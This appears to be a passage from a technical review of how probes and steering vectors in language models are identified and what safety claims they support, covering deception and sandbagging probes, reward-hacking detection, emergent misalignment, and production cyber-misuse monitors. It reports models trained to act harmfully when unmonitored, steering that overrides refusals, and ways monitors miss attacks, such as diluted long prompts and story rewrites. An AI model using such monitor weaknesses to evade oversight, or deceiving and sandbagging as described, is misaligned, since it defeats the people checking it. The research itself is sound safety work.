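The size of the null space depends on what the researcher measures. Llama-3.1-8B assigns a score, or logit, to each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. The full J therefore has far more rows than its 4,096 columns, and its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. If the researcher measures only how formal the text is, J has a single row, and at least 4,095 dimensions have no first-order effect on the measurement.

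The two researchers estimated that the null space takes up 4,039 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,909 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they estimated it from the covariance of the activations, which measures how much activations vary along a direction, not how much that direction affects later layers. These can differ a lot. For example, the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network never varied on natural inputs, but it changed the output when an intervention activated it.

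### Testing the argument on language models

The same two researchers tested the argument on both models with five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a professional email and for a text to a friend, and used the mean difference as the steering vector. They then added a random vector perpendicular to it and compared the generated texts.

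They also tested formality, politeness and humour, with 100 test prompts and ten random vectors per trait. They used word lists and stylistic features to score each text from 0 to 1. To compare scores, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

| Model and trait | Cohen's d, with and without the added vector | Correlation of scores | Random vector alone, relative to steering vector |
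|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.08 | 0.29 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.09 | 0.41 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.07 | 0.04 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.10 | 0.19 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.12 | 0.02 | 95.9% |

In the last column, a random direction did about as well as the steering vector, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to make text more formal or funnier. The most likely explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much. The two researchers also report that adding the steering vector never changed formality scores by more than about 0.022, or 2.5%. Those figures imply scores of roughly 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which left little room for steering to raise them.

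A small Cohen's d doesn't establish that two vectors are equivalent. Suppose the average score is 0.88 without steering and 0.90 with it, and the standard deviation is 0.15. Replacing the steering vector with one that does nothing would give a d of 0.13, which counts as negligible. A proper equivalence test would set a margin that is small compared with the effect of steering and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it.

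The results didn't always meet the 0.2 threshold either. When the two researchers repeated the comparison across four kinds of prompts, the average d for the 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, so every one exceeded it. They had also expected equivalent vectors to give highly correlated scores, and the correlations were low. (Random sampling of the text would lower the correlation even for identical vectors, so this is weaker evidence against them.)

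The added vector may also have been too short to matter. The procedure starts from a random unit vector and scales it so that the sum is about as long as the steering vector. Since adding a perpendicular vector always makes the sum longer than the steering vector, the two lengths can be close only if the added vector is comparatively short. For example, adding a perpendicular unit vector to a steering vector of length 5 gives a length of 5.1 and turns the direction by 11 degrees.

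A random push of one unit would probably be hard to notice whether or not later layers ignored it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that activations in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 10. Pushing them by a tenth of that length, or about one unit, along a mean difference changed the next-token predictions on neutral sentences by 0.0013 to 0.0016 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *How Much is Left?* (2026) steers the same model along a probe for the remaining length of its answer. At layer 16, a push of −4 units left the text fluent, while −12 made a quarter of the answers run to the length limit. In the other direction, +4 was enough to make most of them do so.

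One test did use an added vector as long as the steering vector. The two researchers measured how far this addition moved the logits, and divided by the distance between the logits under the steering vector and under a random vector of the same length. They took ratios below 1 as support for the null-space argument. But suppose the steering vector moves the logits by a distance a, and a random vector moves them by b in an unrelated direction. To first order, the ratio is then

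b / √(a² + b²),

which is below 1 even if there is no null space at all. If a and b are equal, it is 0.71. The six reported ratios range from 0.49 to 0.90 and average 0.70, so the supposedly invisible addition moved the logits about as much as the steering vector did.

The two researchers also compared two ways of extracting a vector for the same trait. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32 but similar measured effects. This is weak evidence that different vectors can have the same effect, because one of the methods uses a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. Reversing it would turn −0.54 into +0.54, which is a strong similarity in thousands of dimensions, where random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If two vectors that point in partly opposite directions do have similar effects when added, the steering may have had little effect on the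 scores.

The null-space argument is correct for any direction that has no effect on later layers. These experiments don't show how many such directions a language model has.

### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

A 2024 experiment had already produced a more striking example of different vectors with similar effects. It started from a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in Python when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then searched for a vector perpendicular to the first that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16, then for a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The main test prompt was a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model would normally refuse. More than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors made it write code instead. Most of the later ones produced refusals, and some produced harmful answers.

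One proposed explanation is that each vector contains a small part of a single true "write code" direction. Something similar happens in the three-entry example. The shortest vector with the desired effect is (1.33, −0.67, 0.67), which has no component in the null space. The two perpendicular vectors, (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 2), have cosine similarities of 0.82 and 0.58 with it. Both work because they have a large enough component along the shortest one.

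For this explanation to hold, the vectors would have to be long enough to contain enough of the true direction despite typically having a small cosine with it. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can have a typical cosine of at most 0.035 with the true direction. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022. The vectors had a length of about 20, and those shrunk to length 7 stopped producing code.

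A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 to the true direction has a component of 0.7 along it. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of 0.10 to have the same component, which is possible because an unsupervised search found that vector. But a random vector of length 20 would typically have a component of 0.44, more than half of what is needed, so random vectors only somewhat longer should often produce code too.

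Averaging the vectors further tested whether only their shared component mattered. If so, the average of 20 coding vectors should still work, because it would keep all of that component. The plain average produced a refusal, but averages scaled back up to the length of the individual vectors did produce code. The response therefore seems to depend on more than one component.

The other main explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16, which are nonlinear, turn perpendicular changes at layer 8 into similar changes at layer 16. In a follow-up check with a prompt about feeding a cat, the coding vectors produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors didn't. This shows that the similarity extends beyond the prompt used in the search, but it doesn't explain why so many of these vectors exist, because the search had selected them for this property.

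### Later attempts and partial support

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they then trained further vectors perpendicular to the original to see whether any worked as well. None did, and accuracy fell with each additional vector.

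This means that steering vectors don't always have many perpendicular substitutes. It doesn't refute the 2024 result, because the model, the layers and the training objective were all different. Making a model switch to code may also be much easier than raising its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

The same study supports the idea that different vectors can have similar effects. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector at each layer and measured the average change each caused at the end of the network. Excluding the last layer's vector, any two of these changes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. But when the change caused by an earlier vector passed through a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) similarly concludes that refusal vectors produced by different methods act through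 functionally similar pathways, which use about 10% of the connections between the model's components.

Perpendicular vectors can also have the same main effect but differ in other ways. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model can detect concepts that researchers have injected into its activations. The study removed the mean-difference direction for detection from the concept vectors and found three perpendicular directions that each still triggered detection. Each had its own pattern of responses and seemed to encode a different contrast in meaning. A researcher who recorded only whether detection occurred would have missed these differences. The position of a concept along the mean difference explained only 31% of the variance in detection rates, while a ridge regression on 4,500 features in later layers explained 62%.

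A vector can even improve a model's accuracy without representing a skill such as reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training, but its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

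*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that such direct effects on words are common. It tests steering towards a target word with mean-difference vectors for 24 families of concepts, and argues that steering works when the direction lines up with the model's output matrix. If so, a failed attempt at steering doesn't show that the concept is absent, since the model may encode it nonlinearly or in a direction that doesn't line up with the output matrix.

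### Reading a feature and changing it

Even if a network has one clear direction for a feature, the best vector for reading the feature usually differs from the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation is

h = f₁(1, 0) + f₂(0.6, 0.8),

where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of two features. The two feature directions aren't perpendicular, since their cosine similarity is 0.6.

To raise f₁ by one without changing f₂, we add (1, 0). But we can't read f₁ with the same vector, because (1, 0)·h = f₁ + 0.6f₂. To read f₁ alone we need (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the first feature's direction and 0 with the second's. If we add this reading vector to the activation, f₁ rises by 1.56 and f₂ falls by 0.94. The two vectors would be the same only if the feature directions were perpendicular. In the terms used earlier, (1, −0.75) is the filter for f₁ and (1, 0) is its activation pattern.

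Suppose a later layer reads f₁ with the vector (1, −0.75). A push of length one raises that reading the most, by 1.25, when it is along this vector. A push of the same length along (1, 0) raises it by only 1 but doesn't change the second feature. Which vector steers best therefore depends on whether we count side effects.

Sadeghi and Becker kept the side effects equal. They compared directions of the form

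(S + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the mean difference and S is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction close to a well-fitted probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. For each direction, they adjusted the strength of the push until it changed the predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

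In all six combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But on truthfulness, directions near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. Across ten layers, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 cases.

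The result for sentiment was less clear. At first, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But the probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. Because the best steering vector can depend on a detail of the prompts, it is a poor candidate for the direction the network uses for sentiment.

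They also tested the prediction that only the component of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. Across the directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the predicted sizes were also fairly close to the measured ones, so the perpendicular part of the vector seems to have little effect on the target behaviour in those cases, which fits the null-space argument. For sentiment in the same two models, intermediate directions steered more strongly than predicted, so the perpendicular part had an effect too.

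### Evidence that narrows the choice

Gradients can remove some of the ambiguity because they give the rows of J. A researcher can use them to calculate which parts of a steering vector have a first-order effect and drop the rest. In the three-entry example, this leaves (1.33, −0.67, 0.67), whichever of the equivalent vectors the researcher started with. But a dormant direction can have a large gradient, so the researcher should also check how much ordinary activations vary along the vector.

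More varied prompts help if later layers respond differently to them. Suppose that on a second prompt the rows of J are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The vector (2, 0, 0) still raises the first output by 2, but (0, −2, 2) now has no effect on either output. A vector has no effect across a set of prompts only if it lies in the null space of J for every prompt. The null-space argument includes the claim that more prompts won't help, because later layers ignore the same directions each time. In a nonlinear network, J generally changes from prompt to prompt, so this claim needs testing.

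The researcher should check a vector's effect on individual prompts as well as its average effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors extracted with different types of prompts. Their average effects were similar, but vectors of every type moved 29% to 43% of the samples in the wrong direction. Two vectors with the same average effect could therefore help and harm quite different prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how similarly two prompts represent a concept and whether they need a similar steering strength.

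Subtracting the vector is another useful check. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes tests on models trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring them. In an earlier study of these models, both adding and subtracting a mean-difference vector made them choose the harmful action. The vector affected the behaviour, but it can't have been a simple scale from harmless to harmful.

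A vector optimised on a single prompt did better. Adding it reversed 93.4% of one model's harmless choices, and subtracting it reversed 83.4% of the harmful ones. But the training prompt mattered a lot. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, only three of 24 such vectors overcame the model's refusals on more than 70% of harmful requests.

Measurements at several layers can show whether two vectors have the same effect inside the network or only on the final answer. If a vector turns on a feature that the network uses, activations in later layers should resemble those from ordinary prompts with that feature. Similarity between the steering vectors is weaker evidence. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other but no effect on the model's behaviour.

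Comparisons also need a common scale for steering strength. A push of one unit is about 10% of an activation's length in the Llama layer that Sadeghi and Becker studied, but 0.0025% in the Gemma layer, where activations have a length of about 40,000. The choice of scale and controls can also affect broader conclusions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) attributes an apparent increase in steerability with model size to the way a simple analysis measured steerability. With the same 24 concepts and a consistent measure, the paper found no significant trend.

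Matching side effects also gives a fairer comparison with random vectors. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random vectors with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Some of the effect in Llama and Qwen therefore comes from disturbing answers that were already unstable, but most of it depends on the direction.

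## Which safety claims depend on reading the weights?

Some conclusions that safety researchers draw from probes and steering vectors require only accurate scores, while others hold only if a particular direction or set of neurons is the right one.

| Claim | What it needs | Role of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| This monitor flags bad behaviour | Accurate scores on the inputs it meets in deployment | They matter only through the scores |
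| The behaviour sits in these neurons or this direction | A unique, stable answer with a causal effect | The claim is about them |
| We removed the direction, so the behaviour is gone | The behaviour depends on the direction, and nothing can substitute for it | They determine what the researcher removes |
| Two models or training stages share a direction | Stable vectors in comparable coordinates | The researcher compares them directly |
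| We found no such representation | A method that would probably have found it | A badly fitted direction can miss it |

### The case for ignoring the weights

The problems described so far don't rule out using a probe as a monitor. A monitor has to flag the right conversations. If it does so on new data, its weights don't need to be unique or resemble the network's own computation.

One of the most accurate recent monitors, the Iris Cyber Probe, has no single direction to read. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe checks a large language model called Beam for signs that it is helping with a cyberattack. The probe takes Beam's activations at every token, passes them through a nonlinear function, and feeds the result to a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the conversation. It has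 about 350,000 parameters.

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on over a million labelled pieces of agent sessions, each covering one request, action or explanation. They set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a difficult validation set. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. A language model supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with its labels.

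In a replay of earlier attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Attackers who could adapt to the probe might succeed more often than in the replay.

Reading the probe's weights would not strengthen any of these results, but the results apply only to inputs that resemble the test data.

### When equally accurate probes disagree

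In the running example, least squares with unlimited data gives the weights (1, 0), and ridge with α = 0.1 gives (0.52, 0.43). When both features equal 1, the two probes give scores of 1 and 0.95. If the second feature is −1 instead, the scores are 1 and 0.09, but a held-out test would include hardly any such inputs.

Suppose each probe becomes a monitor that raises an alarm on the top 16% of scores, and the threshold stays fixed after deployment. If the features are normally distributed and only their correlation changes, the monitors behave like this:

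| Correlation in deployment | Squared error, (1, 0) | Squared error, (0.52, 0.43) | Flagged by (1, 0) | Flagged by (0.52, 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 16% | 8% |
| −0.99 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 16% | 0% |

In the last row, the ridge monitor never raises an alarm, and its squared error is close to the 2.00 that a constant prediction would give. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.84 with x₁, so it ranks inputs fairly well. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would hide most of the failure.

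In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, some of them among networks that differed only in their random seed.

A monitor only has to predict well, but it has to do so on the inputs that arrive after deployment. Two monitors with the same validation score can perform differently on those inputs because their weights differ. When the features have names, a researcher might notice this risk by reading the weights, since the weight of 0.43 on x₂ shows that the monitor relies on a feature that could change. Most probes use raw activations, where nobody can easily spot such a feature, so the researcher has to test the monitor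 on data with different correlations.

### Production probes and long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports many such tests on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data also included very long prompts, which they made by adding large amounts of computer code to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers mostly left long prompts out of training because the activations don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and training one probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

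| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 2.95% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% |
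| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% |

(An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The windowed version does this within stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.)

The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, and the 900,000 tokens of code around it score −1 each. The average is then −0.9993, almost the same as without the attack. A moving average detects the attack because it covers only a few tokens at a time, but a long harmless prompt also gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. The moving-average probe also wrongly flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

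Nobody could have predicted this failure by inspecting the weight vector, because a direction that works well on single tokens can still make a useless monitor if the rest of the system dilutes its scores.

Kramár and colleagues also observed something close to underspecification. They trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Another seed often did much better on the test data, but they could not identify it from the validation data. The choice of architecture made a larger difference. The median seed's test loss was 0.064 for the averaged linear probe and 0.025 for the best architecture.

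The windowed probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both still missed many adapted attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%. Sending the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Flash gave a lower overall error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

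Deception is a harder test because nobody can collect examples of every kind of lie in advance. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on one kind of lie and tested it on three others. The training set had 231 answers from role-play scenarios, 172 of them deceptive, and the activations came from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

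In two of the test sets, the model plays a trader who may have used inside information. In one it has to report on the trade, and in the other it has to confirm that it did nothing wrong. The third covers sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on some tasks. The role-play probe had AUROCs of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging.

The activations contained more information than the role-play probe picked up. Yoo and Skapars took the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations and trained new probes on them with each test set's own labels. The new probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The role-play probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play but transferred badly. With only 231 examples in 4,096 dimensions, many different directions could fit the training data.

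They then searched for components that would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on part of the test set, and stopped when the gain was negligible. The weights always came from the role-play data. The probe reached 0.929 on the reports with 15 components on average, and 0.832 on sandbagging with 14. Both scores were measured on examples that the search had not used. A probe fitted only to role-play can therefore detect other lies quite well, provided that someone uses labelled examples of those lies to choose its inputs.

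The role-play probe's weights did not help in choosing the components. Keeping those with the largest weights gave about the same results as using the full activations. Of the 15 components with the largest weights, the search selected one for the reports, one for sandbagging and none for the confirmations. Random selection would have produced slightly more overlap. Anyone who read the largest weights as the model's representation of deception would have been describing features of the role-play dataset instead.

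The search also may not have found a general representation of deception. Five components were selected for two of the three test sets, and none was selected for all three. Random selections of the same sizes would share about four. This low overlap fits three separate subspaces about as well as one shared subspace. It doesn't prove that the three kinds of lie use different directions, because a greedy search may choose arbitrarily among equally good components.

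Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without any test data. They gave a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. The score on the reports is a real improvement, although the ratings look rough. The model gave 6 out of 10 to a component that contrasted denial with giving details, and 3 to one that contrasted denial with admission. It also gave 3 to a component that the search had chosen for two test sets and that mainly separated talk of illness from talk of projects.

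Changing the topic is a weaker test of a probe than changing the kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on honest answers and lies about 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and tested them on two other subjects. Every AUROC was 1.0. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned that surface structure. Testing on a new subject couldn't have revealed whether they had.

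*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a separate probe for each type of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type, compared with about three expected by chance. Several types were easy for many of the probes to detect, so part of what the probes detect seems to be common to different lies.

### "The behaviour is in this direction"

When a probe transfers to a new dataset, its direction separates the classes in both datasets. This doesn't show that the network encodes the concept along that direction, because the datasets may share a confound, like the template in *Rift*, and other directions may transfer equally well. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) trained logistic probes to detect misaligned reasoning in a model that reasons in activations instead of words. It argues that high transfer accuracy implies that misalignment "is encoded along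 a consistent direction", but the accuracy alone doesn't establish this.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers more evidence for its interpretation. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by copying a known solution. Goodfire computed a mean-difference direction from simple synthetic examples of code, then searched internet text for passages that scored highly along it. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat.

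These passages are very different from the code that produced the direction, and they fit its name much better than the formatting tokens that Fel and colleagues found fit "sycophancy". So the direction probably responds to the idea of gaming a measure. The claim that a model "knows" it is cheating is stronger, because a model that reads about cheating also has to represent the topic, and an honest agent that comes across hidden tests might too. Comparing sessions where the agent cheats with sessions where it doesn't, all of them mentioning hidden tests, would help separate these explanations. Goodfire's monitors can be useful either way, and the company reports that they catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning.

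Separate causal tests help with claims about location. In work described on its alignment blog, OpenAI compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, ranked SAE features by how much more they contributed to the misaligned answers, and kept the top 100. Many of these features were related to words such as "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The ranking alone could not establish a causal link between a feature and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI measured that link for each feature in a separate step. A ranking based on 35 pairs could still change with a new sample, as the "hallucination neurons" did.

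Claims about deception also need causal tests. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which used both probes and steering, reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always succeed together.

A researcher can avoid part of the problem by using directions that the network already has. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity, and this vector comes from the network's own parameters rather than from a regression. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected such neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. The choice of neurons can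 still be arbitrary, so these results support the claim that the neurons are useful, but not that a behaviour is located only in them.

### "We removed it, so it is gone"

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave in many other situations. This is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed that models trained on different bad examples share a single misalignment direction.

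*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that removing one mean-difference direction at every layer reduced a model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. These large effects are much better evidence than a probe's accuracy.

A second experiment complicates the interpretation. The bad training had changed the model through an adapter, a small set of added weights. When the researchers removed the direction only from the adapter's output, misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. The adapter must therefore be able to cause misalignment by writing something else, which later layers turn into activity along the direction. Removing the direction everywhere also blocks this route. So the behaviour seems to depend on the direction without starting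 there, and editing only the place where the probe found it would have left most of the misalignment intact. The original study also cautioned that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

A model may still be capable of a behaviour that disappears in tests. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone "unlearning" meant to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seem to work like a backdoor. The models do badly on the benchmark in both cases. To support a claim that the knowledge is gone, a researcher would have to try to recover it, for example with different prompts, brief retraining or newly fitted probes.

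### "These models share a direction"

Soligo and colleagues based their claim partly on cosine similarities, mostly above 0.8, between models trained on different bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested whether this holds more widely, using versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B trained on other kinds of data. Removing a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction made that model less misaligned, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model with the same base made it significantly more misaligned. At least in this case, the two models don't share one direction that causes the behaviour.

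*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that the cosines of 0.8 came from models that all started from the same released model, so the experiments show that different updates to one starting point converge. The shared starting point does at least make the cosines meaningful, because models trained separately have different axes and a cosine between their directions means little.

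A probe can be moved between such models if their activations are expressed in comparable terms. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) represents each activation by its similarity to a shared set of anchor examples. A probe trained on one model and one set of mathematics problems, then applied to a different model and a different set, scored 7.4 points higher than a standard probe applied to new problems on the same model. Results were less consistent for probes that detect harmful content. Successful transfer suggests that two models arrange examples similarly, and it is a more sensible test of this than comparing the probes' raw weight vectors.

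When comparing stages of training, it matters whether the researcher refits the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid triggering a probe, which could teach them to hide the signal. It then fitted a new linear probe at each checkpoint and found that harmful and harmless examples were nearly as separable as in the original model. This is good evidence that the information remained decodable, but it doesn't show whether the direction separating the examples stayed the same, because each checkpoint had its own probe.

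To test that, a researcher could apply the original probe to the later checkpoints and compare the directions. The comparison needs a baseline from repeated fits on a single checkpoint. In the puzzle-solving network that Rodrigues and Kang studied, changing only the seed gave a cosine of about 0.71, so a similar value between two checkpoints wouldn't show that training had moved the direction.

### "We found no such representation"

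Yoo and Skapars's results show how easily a search can miss an internal sign of sandbagging. An auditor with only the role-play probe might have concluded that the model had no such sign, although a probe trained on sandbagging itself detected a clear one.

How strongly a negative result suggests that attacks are rare depends on the method's detection rate. Suppose a monitor detects a share s of attacks and flags none of 1,000 long prompts. If a share p of the prompts are attacks, the chance of no alarms is at most (1 − ps)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this bound to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 0.003/s. Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe detected about 97% of long attacks, so its limit would be 0.3%. Their averaged linear probe detected only 0.87%, so its limit would be 34%.

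Auditors rarely know how often their methods would detect a hidden behaviour, but they can estimate this by planting one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests its new tool on a benchmark in which automated auditors investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Auditors with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods, and some succeeded without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment. If auditors do well on such tests, their failure to find a hidden behaviour is some evidence that it is absent, at least for behaviours similar to the planted ones.

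### What the laboratories rely on

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

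That seems a reasonable role for probes, given how they behave when the inputs change. An imperfect monitor can add useful alarms to other safeguards, but a monitor working alone would have to handle every new kind of input. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced its own turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and planned to measure progress by empirical feedback.

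Translating activations into text avoids reading a weight vector, but it raises a similar question of identifiability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that reads like an explanation but means something else. However, the descriptions became more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.
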